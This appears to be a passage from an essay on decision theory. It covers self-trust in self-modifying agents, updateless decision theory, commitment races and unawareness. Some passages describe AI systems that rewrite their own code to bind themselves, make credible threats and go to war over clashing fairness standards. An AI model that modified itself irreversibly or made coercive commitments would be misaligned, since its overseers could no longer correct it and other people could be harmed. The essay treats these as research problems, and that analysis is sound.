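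They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which chooses each response separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the example of the red and green buttons, where it could then gain by modifying itself to press green.

The second theorem keeps the fairness assumption and adds another, Policy Coordination, which rules out such traps. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good as the one the agent would take. The button example violates this condition because pressing green twice is better overall, but pressing green looks worse on each occasion. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues object to their own proof on the grounds that the agent trusts itself only because they assumed it thinks well of its own decisions.

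Their third theorem replaces this assumption with five narrower ones, so that the agent has to reason about how it will decide. In terms of the skipper and her padlock, it requires the following:

| Assumption | What it requires of the skipper at dawn |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Using the padlock settles what she does at noon and nothing else, and it cannot force her to modify herself again. |
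| Fine-Grained Fairness | Using the padlock is worth exactly as much as pretending to use it and then staying in port anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | She considers taking the most suitable action now and leaving noon to "whatever the best combination of dawn and noon actions has me do then". She expects this to be worth at least as much as the best combination spelled out action by action. |
| Action Coordination | She is certain that the noon action she would rate best on its own also belongs to the best combination. |
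| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | She is certain that at noon she will take whatever action her rule rates highest, though she need not know which one that is. |

The proof uses these assumptions to show that the padlock gains her nothing. By fairness, using the padlock is worth the same as pretending to use it and then staying in port, which cannot be worth more than the best combination of dawn and noon actions. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than a good dawn action followed by that combination's noon action. Action Coordination lets her replace that noon action with whatever her rule picks at noon, and because she knows her decision procedure, she knows she will do this even without the padlock.

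This proof respects the Vingean principle in that the skipper never has to know whether she will sail. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding assumption. Suppose that by her dawn beliefs sailing at noon is worth 4.2 and staying is worth 0. She must then expect at least 4.2 from whatever her rule picks, before she has worked out what that is. If she expects only 3, because she thinks she might misapply the rule, she expects to gain 1.2 by fixing the decision at dawn. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle, because the agent must estimate the quality of its future actions as well as if it knew what they were.

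The assumption also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own expected values, and no computer could run the best-known framework for doing this consistently. The narrow range of modifications is another limitation, although Demski and colleagues expect that a considerably wider range is possible. They suspect that some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent never finishes observing the effects of a permanent change to its behaviour.

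The theorem also leaves part of Garrabrant's problem unsolved, because the skipper at noon chooses her action by the same prior she used at dawn. She may have worked out more of what that prior recommends, and she can respond to the barometer, but she does not have better beliefs about arithmetic. The theorem therefore covers a later self that finishes the earlier self's calculation, but not yet one that has found out the earlier self was wrong about the tide.

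### Attempts to weaken the assumptions

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class and assumed that they always work. In the second, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a skipper can disrupt her noon decision by going without sleep as well as by deliberately restricting her later choices. Demski says in online notes (abramdemski, 2025) that the second paper grew out of a conference talk he gave, after which Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of the agent communicate.

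*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the unknown chess move by letting the agent underrate its future choice by some amount $\varepsilon$, and shows that this error does not grow in the rest of the proof. If the skipper underrates "whatever my rule picks" by 1.2, no modification can look more than 1.2 better to her than leaving herself alone. The paper then considers an agent that faces a long series of similar decisions and learns by the method Oesterheld and colleagues proposed, testing hypotheses about which choice brings the highest reward. The average error over all the rounds goes to zero.

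This result also requires that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in another. The paper gives an example where the result fails without this condition. One action is worth 0.9 if the agent chooses well elsewhere and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while a second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent takes the first only when it chooses badly elsewhere, and the second only when it chooses well, the first yields 0.2 and the second 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, so the condition excludes some of the cases that made updateless choice attractive.

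The paper offers a way to remove the condition. The agent commits to trying every combination of responses again and again, though less and less often, to learn what each is worth. It can do this without rewriting itself, by testing the behaviour that a modification would produce. The method doesn't help an agent that faces a decision only once. A low average error is also weak protection against a permanent change. An agent that overrates self-modification in one round out of a million has an average error close to zero, but if it rewrites itself in that round, it may be a different agent in all later rounds.

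### Deferring to one's own later beliefs

Logical induction, the theory that treats probabilities as market prices, does cover a later self with better beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a result they call *self-trust*. Write $P_n(\phi)$ for the inductor's price for a sentence $\phi$ on day $n$, and $f(n)$ for some later day. Informally, the theorem is

$$P_n\big(\phi \mid P_{f(n)}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

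Conditional on its later price for $\phi$ being above $p$, the inductor already assigns $\phi$ a probability of at least about $p$. The sign $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall goes to zero as $n$ increases.

The exact statement avoids conditional probabilities, and it uses a smooth switch $S$, which rises from 0 to 1 as the later price goes from $p$ to slightly above it. Traders need this because their orders have to respond smoothly to prices. With $\mathbf{1}(\phi)$ equal to 1 if $\phi$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $E_n$ for the inductor's expected value on day $n$, the theorem is

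$$E_n[\mathbf{1}(\phi)\, S] \gtrsim p\, E_n[S].$$

This has to hold because a trader could otherwise profit. Suppose the inductor puts a 40% chance on its later price for "the digit is even" being above 90 cents. By the theorem, it should charge at least 36 cents for a share in "the digit is even *and* the later price is above 90 cents". If it charges only 20 cents, a trader can buy one of these shares and sell nine-tenths of a share in "the later price is above 90 cents" for 36 cents, which puts it 16 cents ahead. If the later price turns out to be lower, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps the 16 cents. If it is above 90 cents, the trader owes 90 cents but holds a share that it can sell for more than that. A trader that could do this repeatedly would exploit the market, and no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor.

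The earlier self can trust the later price without knowing what it will be or following the reasoning behind it. This is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires, and it is weaker than what the proof-based agent needed. The earlier self treats a later price of 95 cents as a reason to be about 95% confident, not certain. Like the theory's other guarantees, this trust holds only in the long run, so an inductor may lack it in the early days.

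The theorem is about an inductor's view of its own later prices. According to *Abram Demski*, MATS's page on the research he supervises, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting updateless decision theory and studies trust between agents that update. In his model, one inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents AI progress. He asks when the first should trust the second.

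### Why the burden falls on the older plan

An agent that defers to its later self's beliefs can also have reason to let that self decide. Suppose the skipper thinks at dawn that there is a 90% chance of enough water at the harbour mouth. Sailing is worth 6 if there is enough and −12 if she runs aground, and staying in port is worth 0. By her dawn beliefs, sailing is worth 4.2. At noon she will do the sum and know whether there is enough water. If she waits until then, she will sail only if it is safe, which is worth 5.4 by her dawn beliefs, so at dawn she prefers to leave the decision until noon.

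The general argument is Good's theorem about free information, with further thinking in place of an observation. Let $u(a)$ be the value of action $a$. For an inductor that has run long enough,

$$E_n\big[\max_a E_{f(n)}[u(a)]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E_n\big[E_{f(n)}[u(a)]\big] \;\approx\; \max_a E_n[u(a)].$$

The left side is what the earlier self expects if the later self chooses by its own beliefs. The right side is what the earlier self expects from the best action it could commit to now. The step from the middle to the right uses another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, that an inductor's present estimate of a quantity comes to agree with its present estimate of its later estimate of that quantity.

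There is no similar result in favour of deferring to an earlier self that knows less. At noon the skipper remembers that at dawn she thought there was a 90% chance of enough water, but she has since calculated that there isn't enough, and her old estimate gives her no reason to doubt the calculation. Her dawn self would have withdrawn the plan to sail on learning this, so she does what her dawn self would have asked by dropping the plan, rather than by keeping to it because she made it.

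So a later self that knows more needs a special reason to act on the older plan. The inequality assumes that the later self has the same goals, that its new beliefs are improvements, and that the value of an action does not depend on how the agent would have chosen in other circumstances. It also assumes that thinking uses no resources, an assumption that research on bold and cautious agents has already addressed. When one of these assumptions fails, the later self may have a reason to follow the older plan, and the strength of that reason depends on which assumption fails.

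### When the later self remembers or reasons less well

A skipper who has forgotten the morning's barometer reading knows less than she did when she made her plan. If she finds "sail today" in her log, she should sail. She would have written it only after a steady reading, so she can infer that the chance of a storm is one in six, which makes sailing worth 3. She doesn't need to defer to the plan about how to act, because she can treat it as a message from someone better informed and update on it as she would on the reading itself.

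Poor judgement is harder to handle, because the later self has new conclusions and has to decide how much they are worth. Suppose the skipper has been awake all night when she does her sum about the tide, and that in this state she gets such sums right only 60% of the time. The sum says that she will run aground. She began with a 90% chance of enough water, so the chance is now

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6} \approx 86\%,$$

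and sailing is still worth about 3.4. If she had slept and could get 99% of her sums right, the same answer would reduce the chance to 8%, and she should stay in port. With these figures she should keep to the plan whenever the sum has less than about an 82% chance of being right.

Once again, she only needs to weigh the evidence properly. But a person too tired to add correctly may also be too tired to notice that she can't. If her dawn self expects her to trust her sum, it values leaving the decision to her at about 2.8, compared with 4.2 for telling her to sail. It then has a reason to bind her, or at least to give her a rule she can apply in any condition, such as keeping to the plan if she has been awake for more than twenty hours.

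The self-trust theorem doesn't help the skipper here, because it concerns the prices the inductor's program would produce if it ran correctly. When she is tired, she resembles a computer with a fault, so her earlier self needs separate evidence about how often she goes wrong.

### When the later self wants something else

Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will change what he wants. His later self may have perfectly accurate beliefs about the island, and he can accept them all while refusing to let that self steer the ship. The inequality fails for him because his later self will choose the action that is best under a different $u$.

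This gives the earlier self a reason to use the ropes, but it doesn't give the later self a reason to keep to the plan if the ropes break. By then he wants to stay on the island, and his earlier preference gives him a reason to act otherwise only if he still regards the new desire as a temptation. Strotz's consumer, who planned to wait for 15 units of pleasure and now prefers 10 at once, is in the same position. A change of values is a better explanation of why an agent precommits than of why it would keep an unenforced plan.

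A later self may also act on different values because it has *learned* what it should value. Demski considers this case in *Geometric UDT*. People build a powerful AI when they do not know what they themselves value. It might be puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the AI will find out within three seconds of being switched on. If they value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100, and if they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. These are the values of the four possible policies, judged from the prior:

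| Policy | People care only about the world they live in | People also care about the other possible world |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, an updateless AI makes what people value, as an updateful one would. The second column shows the case where puppy-lovers also count the puppies the AI would have made if people had turned out to love rainbows, and rainbow-lovers count rainbows in the same way. An updateless AI then makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that the people around it want puppies.

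Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses about values as parties to a bargain. If they cannot agree, the AI does what an updateful agent would do, which is worth 90 to puppy-lovers and 100 to rainbow-lovers. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over those amounts, a standard rule called the *Nash bargaining solution*. This rules out any policy that leaves puppy-lovers with nothing. In this example neither party can gain without the other losing, so both get the same amounts as without a deal, and the AI can make what people turn out to value. In other cases the two might trade, and both would do better than under an updateful AI.

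A commenter replied that if people care about both worlds equally, the AI should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would follow if the even odds described what people want, but he meant the odds to describe people's uncertainty about their true values. If those values concern puppies, an AI that always makes rainbows is a catastrophe for them. He acknowledges that the proposal fails if two of the hypotheses have exactly opposite values, because any gain for one is then a loss for the other, and the product can no longer favour any improvement over the fallback.

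If an agent has true values that it can discover, a later self that has discovered them has a better claim to decide than an earlier self that could only guess. Anyone who wants to hold the later self to the old plan must first show that its values have drifted, and that it hasn't just learned what they were.

### When somebody responds to the plan

Omega's game is different because the two selves can agree about everything except what to do. If the digit is even, the earlier self would accept that result immediately but still want the later self to pay. The inequality does not apply because the value of refusing when the digit is even includes what refusers lose when it is odd.

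The skipper can face the same conflict with an insurer. Suppose the insurer takes 1 off her premium every morning if it predicts that she will stay in port whenever the barometer is falling. She has since learned to calculate whether a storm will really hit. Out of 100 mornings, the barometer falls on 40, and on 10 of those no storm follows. Sailing on these 10 mornings would gain her 60, but the insurer would foresee it and she would lose discounts worth 100. On one of these mornings, she has a correct forecast and has already received the discount. Sailing would now gain her 6, but her earlier self still wants her to stay in port, even though it accepts the forecast.

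Here she has a reason to follow the older plan that doesn't depend on whose beliefs are better. An updateful agent may still reject that reason, on the same grounds that led some philosophers to refuse Omega. If she accepts it, she should follow the plan only as far as the insurer's behaviour justifies. With a discount of 0.5 she would give up 60 to save 50, and the plan would not be worth keeping. If the insurer sets its price by the age of the boat, her policy doesn't affect the price. If the insurer can check her calculations, it can offer the discount to skippers who stay in port only when a storm is coming, and she can then use what she has learned. The answer also depended on the other party's behaviour when Omega used biased coins.

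The later self can often judge these facts about the predictor better. If the skipper discovers at noon that the insurer's predictions are no better than chance, her earlier self would want her to sail. But if she let every discovery release her from the plan, she would be back to doing whatever looks best at noon. A fact can release her if it is equally true in all the cases the insurer considers when it sets her premium. The insurer's poor record meets this test, but the news that today's storm will miss the harbour doesn't, because it is true in only some of those cases.

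## Committing early when others can predict the choice

The skipper and her insurer could both gain from a policy that the insurer could foresee. In other cases, two parties want the same thing but only one can have it. In the game of chicken, for example, each driver wants the other to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, uses a version in which one driver can predict the other perfectly.

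### Chicken against a perfect predictor

The predictor moves first. It either swerves or dares (drives straight on), and the agent sees this move before making its own. The agent gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only the agent swerves, and −10 if they crash. Suppose each gets −0.5 if both swerve, and the predictor's payoffs mirror the agent's.

The agent can respond to each of the two moves in two ways, so it has four policies. The predictor knows which policy the agent has and makes the move that is better for itself.

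| The agent's policy | The predictor's best move | The agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Dare | −1 |
| Do the opposite of the predictor | Dare | −1 |
| Copy the predictor | Swerve | −0.5 |
| Always dare | Swerve | 0 |

An agent that decides after seeing the predictor's move will do the opposite, because that is the best response to either move. The predictor foresees this and dares, so the agent swerves and gets −1. If the agent always dares, the predictor foresees that and swerves, so the agent gets 0 and never has to crash. But this works only if the agent really would have dared against a predictor that had dared, losing 10 when it could have lost 1. Macé and colleagues liken this to Newcomb's problem. The predictor moves first, but it is responding to a choice the agent has yet to make.

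Economists have long studied Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees the commitment before choosing. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) compares them with games in which one player can simulate the other. An agent facing a perfect predictor has the committing player's advantage without having to announce anything. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this costless commitment. Its example is a traveller stranded in a desert, whom a passing driver will rescue only if he expects her to pay him in town. An agent that follows causal decision theory knows it would break its promise on arrival, so it needs a way to bind itself, which usually means giving something up. An agent that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, treats its way of deciding as if it were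 public when the driver predicts well, and so it pays without having to bind itself.

In chicken, always daring is the better policy only if the predictor is very accurate. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the predictor is right about whether the agent would drive on. Always daring is worth $-10(1-\alpha)$, because the agent crashes whenever the predictor wrongly expects it to give way. Doing the opposite of the predictor is worth $-\alpha$. Daring is therefore better only if $\alpha$ is above 10/11, or about 91%, whereas paying Omega was already the better policy at 55%.

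### The race to commit

The agent that always dares wins because the predictor adapts to it. Two drivers who can predict each other fairly well may both see that a driver known to dare will win. If both commit to daring, they crash and get −10 each.

Both drivers can commit without either being reckless. Suppose each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other has already committed, and expects an uncommitted opponent to give way. Each then expects a payoff of −0.5 from committing. Holding back has an expected payoff of −1, because the other driver would notice and dare. So both commit, each overlooking that the other could make the same calculation.

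Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, generalised this case. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how a situation arose, even if somebody created it by making a threat. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore control what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

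Which commitment comes first depends on the order in which each agent learns about the others, not on clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so it can commit first by thinking less. This leads to the same race to decide while uninformed that Demski feared for policy selection. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it early. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

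In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, each sees the other as the bully and they go to war, although both meant only to defend themselves. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. If they have to divide 100 units of energy, and the Nash AI can use at most 50 while the other can use all 100, the Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI about 33 and the other about 67. The Nash AI therefore demands 50 and the other demands 67, which is more than the 100 units available.

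Kokotajlo doesn't claim that such disasters are the normal outcome. He considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, and answers that software can bind itself by changing its own code, may make more believable threats, and may care less about its reputation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet a committed opponent. He uses the ultimatum game, in which two players share \$10 only if they agree on a split. If he thinks \$5 is fair and the other player demands \$6, he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, so that the other player averages slightly less than \$5. He would accept a demand for \$9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so the other player gains nothing by committing early to a greedy demand.

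This deters a player who takes the rule into account before making a demand. A player who has already committed to \$6, or who sincerely thinks \$6 is fair, will demand it anyway. Negotiations then fail about one time in six, and Yudkowsky averages \$3.33 instead of the \$4 he could have had. His rule still limits the loss, since a small disagreement about fairness leads only to a small chance of getting nothing.

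Wei Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. This leaves the more modest claim that the proposed method can stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. The original advice is also hard to distinguish from the race itself. Two drivers who both follow it will each commit without knowing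 the other's choice, which is how the drivers in the example crashed.

### Responding well and giving others a hold

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that these races come from a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. If a driver lets her action depend on what her opponent does, she can always avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can make her swerve by driving straight. If she ignores what he does, he can't pressure her this way, but she also can't swerve in response when he really won't stop. Good's theorem about free information does not apply, because her opponent responds to how she would use what she learns.

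She can also learn about her opponent without watching him. Thinking about what he might do amounts to roughly simulating him, and she can infer something about his incentives from even elementary game theory. She may therefore regret having thought about the game. If she notices this early, she has a reason to stop thinking and commit at once.

Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything and deciding afterwards which information to use, because the same problem arises when it makes that decision. Suppose the driver learns that her opponent has thrown his steering wheel out of the window, and then asks whether to take this into account. If her answer depends on what she has just learned, he can count on her to swerve. If she decided beforehand to ignore it whatever she learned, she is being updateless about it, and the knowledge does not help her avoid the crash.

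The difficulty would disappear if an agent knew exactly which situations it would face. Soto imagines an agent that will need the trillionth digit of pi only if a television quiz host asks for it. The agent can plan to compute the digit if asked, give the answer and then forget it, which leaves it free to bargain with Omega as if it had never known. But agents seldom know which situations they will face or how each piece of information will be useful.

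So the agent has to use its prior beliefs to judge which dependences will do more good than harm, and Soto argues that no rule can avoid relying on them. A driver who expects others to adapt to her should ignore their commitments, while one who expects to meet a predictor that always dares should respond to them. Neither can check her expectation by thinking about her opponents, because she is still deciding whether to let such thoughts affect what she does.

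Greater intelligence may not help agents much in avoiding commitment races. As a Go player improves, it finds it easier to beat a given human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because the agents get better at finding clever tricks as well as ways to cooperate. He thinks it less likely than not that superintelligent AIs would generally reach the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate without falling into races.

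Soto also considers whether agents that commit early would last longer than agents that always respond to others' commitments. An agent that commits early is betting heavily that its prior is right, and gamblers who stake everything on favourable odds tend to go broke sooner than those who stake only part of their money. But agents that always respond to others' commitments may lose most of what they have to bullies. Soto does not know which effect would be larger.

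### What it is for a decision to depend on information

Soto also gave a formal account of these commitments. In it, a decision depends on a piece of information if different information would have led to a different decision. He calls this dependence "updating" on the information, a broader sense of the word than the one that distinguishes updateful from updateless agents. The skipper who plans to sail only if the barometer is steady updates on the reading in this sense, even if she chose the plan from her prior.

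In this account, an updateless commitment is a promise that future decisions will not depend on certain information. For example, a driver might learn whether the road is icy, whether her brakes work, and whether her opponent still has his steering wheel. She can commit to ignoring any subset of these three facts, so she has eight possible commitments. They range from ignoring nothing, which keeps every decision open, to ignoring all three, which means she will drive the same way whatever she learns about them.

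Committing to ignore both the ice and the steering wheel is stricter than committing to ignore only the steering wheel. But a driver who ignores only the ice is neither more nor less updateless than one who ignores only the steering wheel, because each uses information that the other ignores. So asking how updateless an agent should be makes little sense without also asking what it should be updateless about.

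There are infinitely many things a real agent could learn, so it cannot list the ones it will ignore. It needs a program to sort them, but some ways of sorting them cannot be programmed, because there are more ways to sort an infinite list than there are programs. The program could be a crude rule, such as "ignore any statement that contains the word *dare*". It could also run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each statement to decide whether the agent should use it. The copy would make fewer obvious mistakes than the crude rule, but the agent could not easily predict its decisions. The copy would also have to think about the dangerous information, and an opponent could try to influence its conclusions.

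An agent also learns by finding out how a sorting program behaves, so at every step it must choose between examining a program further and committing to it as it stands. Soto adds a complication that his account sets aside. He thinks that whether one calculation depends on another is partly a matter of who is judging, so two drivers might disagree about whether one of them had kept a promise to ignore the other.

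He doubts that further work on the formalism would reveal which commitments to make. Kokotajlo has suggested a fairly simple commitment, under which an agent could keep reasoning about mathematics and most other things but put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it understood commitment races better. This would work if the agent can easily recognise such topics without thinking about them much. Soto accepts that an agent might notice that whole areas of thought are usually safe, and that such rules of thumb might work very well in practice.

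### Learning a fact without being ruled by it

Yudkowsky objected to the idea that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn things. He thought it should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody is specifically punishing it for knowing something. When it learns something new, it just responds as its past self would have wanted in that situation. The driver who always dares is not harmed by seeing her opponent throw out his steering wheel, because her policy already covers that case.

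Soto fully accepted this. He had sometimes described updateless agents as scared of information, by which he meant that they decide in advance whether to let their actions depend on it. The trade-off concerns that decision, and refusing to look at the information is only one crude way to keep actions from depending on it. He also agreed that updatelessness is what an agent needs if it has a prior and wants only to maximise expected value by that prior.

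Soto's remaining disagreement was about what happens when several such agents meet. Each follows the policy that its own prior rates best, and their priors may differ. Two agents may each demand 60% of the gains, confident that others will give way. Neither has made a mistake in applying its decision theory, but they will clash. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most very capable agents would start with compatible beliefs.

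Other commenters looked for a policy that would use the information without rewarding the bully. Two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of −0.5 each. If one has committed to driving on instead, the other could respond by driving on 6% of the time and swerving otherwise. The bully would then average −0.6, which is worse than he would have done by agreeing to the coin toss. The other driver would average −1.54, compared with −1 if she always swerved.

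Soto asked why she should accept the extra loss of 0.54 once she knows that he has committed. Her only justification is that a policy of accepting it deters bullies, and whether it does depends on the other drivers. Some may have committed before they could consider her policy, and some may punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from theirs.

Soto argues that two programs playing each other can race to commit because neither knows what it will decide until it has finished calculating. Until then, a program may believe that if it decides to dare, the other becomes more likely to swerve, and that belief is enough to start a race. Soto was replying to a commenter who objected that an agent calculating its decision only discovers what the decision was always going to be, so neither program decides first.

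### Updating on calculations but not on observations

A simple compromise is to stay updateless about observations but accept the result of every calculation. Demski was drawn to something like this in 2019. A commenter on Soto's argument defended it because it never gives the agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. If every agent followed the rule, none could gain by committing before it had thought, and the races would end sensibly. The agent would still do well in the more common problems with predictors, such as the desert rescue, because it only has to ignore the *observation* that it has already reached the town.

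It gives up the average gain of \$45 from Omega's game with a digit of pi. The commenter thought such games would be rare. An agent that expected one could also bind itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent to pay on its behalf. Soto answered that equivalent situations may be common when agents bargain, and that an agent may choose such a device badly because it must choose before it has thought much. The commenter was willing to accept some losses, and thought that ignoring one's own calculations in bargaining could easily lead to terrible decisions.

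Soto's more serious worry was that other agents might not follow the same rule. Suppose a driver *sees* that her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel. Under the compromise, she can have a policy of ignoring this and driving on. But if she works out from his program that he will dare, she accepts the result and swerves, so he can take advantage of her by making his commitment easy to calculate. Thinking can therefore still leave her worse off unless her opponents refrain from exploiting what she works out. Soto would adopt the rule if he were sure that everyone else would, but he thought that fairly unlikely, because some agents may commit early from very different priors.

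The line between calculation and observation may not be sharp either. Soto cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that we can't cleanly separate truths that hold by meaning alone from truths that depend on how the world is. The commenter saw no difficulty for an agent with a definite input channel, since whatever arrives through it is an observation and everything else is calculation. Another reader drew the line by whether unlimited computing power would remove the uncertainty, as it would for any digit of pi but not for the result of a coin toss.

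These definitions give different results for an agent that reads the digit off a pocket calculator. If the display counts as an observation, the agent pays Omega and averages \$45. It would refuse and average nothing if it did the sum in its head, so it does better by using the calculator. If the display counts as a calculation because unlimited computing power would have given the same answer, the agent refuses either way. But the display also shows whether the battery works, which no amount of reasoning could have revealed, so the agent has to treat one reading as part calculation and part observation. Soto granted that such cases might not matter much in practice.

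### How far back should the prior lie?

Wyeth would keep even less of the updateless programme, and says he would not build a robot that worked this way. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), he objects that an updateless agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Any agent with a bad enough prior may fail to learn, but he thinks agents with reasonable priors will usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent lacks this protection because it still judges its policies by its initial beliefs.

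An updateless agent can choose at the start to rely on whatever mathematics it later works out, and it will do so if it initially has enough trust in its later reasoning. It gets stuck if it initially trusts that reasoning too little, or believes that others would exploit it for listening to that reasoning. Suppose a driver makes an early mistake about an opponent's code and concludes that the program almost always swerves for drivers who ignore all later calculations. She commits to ignoring them. Later she proves that the program dares against everybody, but her commitment requires her to ignore this proof too. She keeps crashing and loses 10 each time, when she would have lost only 1 by swerving.

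Wyeth also asks how far back the agent's prior should be set, and found that updateless decision theorists disagreed. The most uncompromising answer is as early as possible, even before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the agent would have known only what pure reason could establish about the universe. Wyeth doubts that any prior is safe for this purpose unless it already contains nearly perfect knowledge of our universe.

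A later starting point, when the agent knows at least the basic facts about its world, seems more sensible to Wyeth. He then asks why the agent should not make its commitments at that time. It cannot make them all then because it cannot think through every possible commitment at once. It has to work out later what it would have wanted to promise, and then act as though it had promised. Wyeth concludes that updateless decision theory is, perhaps secretly, about limited computation.

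Wyeth's alternative is for the agent to make commitments as it goes along, using everything it knows at the time. It compares whole policies as an evidential agent would, and binds itself to one if doing so looks best at that point. Decision theorists on the LessWrong forum call the resulting agent "Son of EDT", because an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) has in effect designed its own successor. Son of EDT pays Omega only if it heard of the game before the coin landed. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask an agent to do well in the problems it anticipated, and that this agent should behave about as sensibly as an updateless agent except around the time of its creation.

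Wyeth acknowledges problems with the design. An agent that can modify itself freely may start doing so at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and so repeat the mistake he was trying to avoid. However, it can use all the mathematics it has worked out so far at each modification, and it may need a good deal of mathematics before it concludes that it should modify itself at all. Wyeth also grants that evidential decision theory does not tile. The agent may go through a series of increasingly obscure changes and end up with a policy that nobody can describe neatly.

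Wyeth argues that letting any new agent modify itself is unsafe unless someone can undo the changes, so he does not blame the decision theory for the danger at the start. Perhaps a mature agent will make only sensible changes. He also leaves open a solution within updateless decision theory, a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them. Both approaches require the agent to be willing to wait, which a commitment race penalises if its opponents are already working out what it will do.

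## Possibilities the earlier self never considered

An agent that commits early has had little time to think about its opponents, and it may never have considered some kinds of opponent at all. Macé and colleagues worry about this unawareness, which differs from thinking a possibility unlikely.

Suppose the skipper has always sailed in a hot, dry country and now moves to a cooler coast. She keeps her policy of sailing when the barometer is steady and staying in port when it falls. She has never heard of sea fog, which on this coast often forms when the barometer is steady. If she knew about fog but thought it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, she could still decide what to do in it and add that to her policy. But she has no probability for fog and no idea what sailing in it would be worth.

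Her policy still specifies an action for every barometer reading, but the action may be bad. Suppose storms are as common as before, 20 of the 50 steady mornings without a storm are foggy, and sailing in fog is worth −12, the same as sailing in a storm. Sailing on a steady barometer is then worth −3 on average, but she believes it is worth 3.

A policy can also leave an agent without instructions. For example, a player may discover halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the move she had planned. Macé and colleagues don't think this is a serious difficulty, because she could make a new plan for that case or follow the permitted policy most similar to the old one. But her old plan doesn't specify which of these to do or how to measure similarity.

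The skipper also cannot fill the gap by conditioning on evidence. If she is certain that every morning will be either stormy or clear, she gives every other possibility a probability of zero, and conditioning never raises a probability from zero. She needs another rule for what to believe when she becomes aware of a new possibility.

### A predictor that always dares

In the game of Chicken against a perfect predictor, the agent did best by always daring, because the predictor foresaw this and swerved. Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor, which dares whatever the agent's policy is. They call this type "crazy", but it might dare because it has bound itself to a standard of fairness that the agent has never thought of, or because it likes crashing. A predictor that dares because it has misread the agent also counts as this type.

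Let $p$ be the agent's prior probability that she faces a predictor of this type. If she always dares, she gets 0 against an ordinary predictor and −10 against the other, so the policy is worth $-10p$. If she plans to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the ordinary predictor responds by daring, and she gets −1 against both types. Swerving is therefore the better plan when $p$ is above 1/10.

An agent who knows about both types can do this sum before the game. Now suppose that she has thought only of ordinary predictors. She expects to get 0 by always daring, so she adopts that policy, and then the predictor dares. By her own beliefs this could not happen. Macé and colleagues assume that the surprise makes her realise that some predictors dare regardless (though she might have wondered instead whether her eyes were deceiving her). They consider three ways in which she could respond:

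1. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her plan.
2. An *open-minded* agent works out what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now. She then follows the policy that this prior rates best, choosing among those that fit what she has already done.
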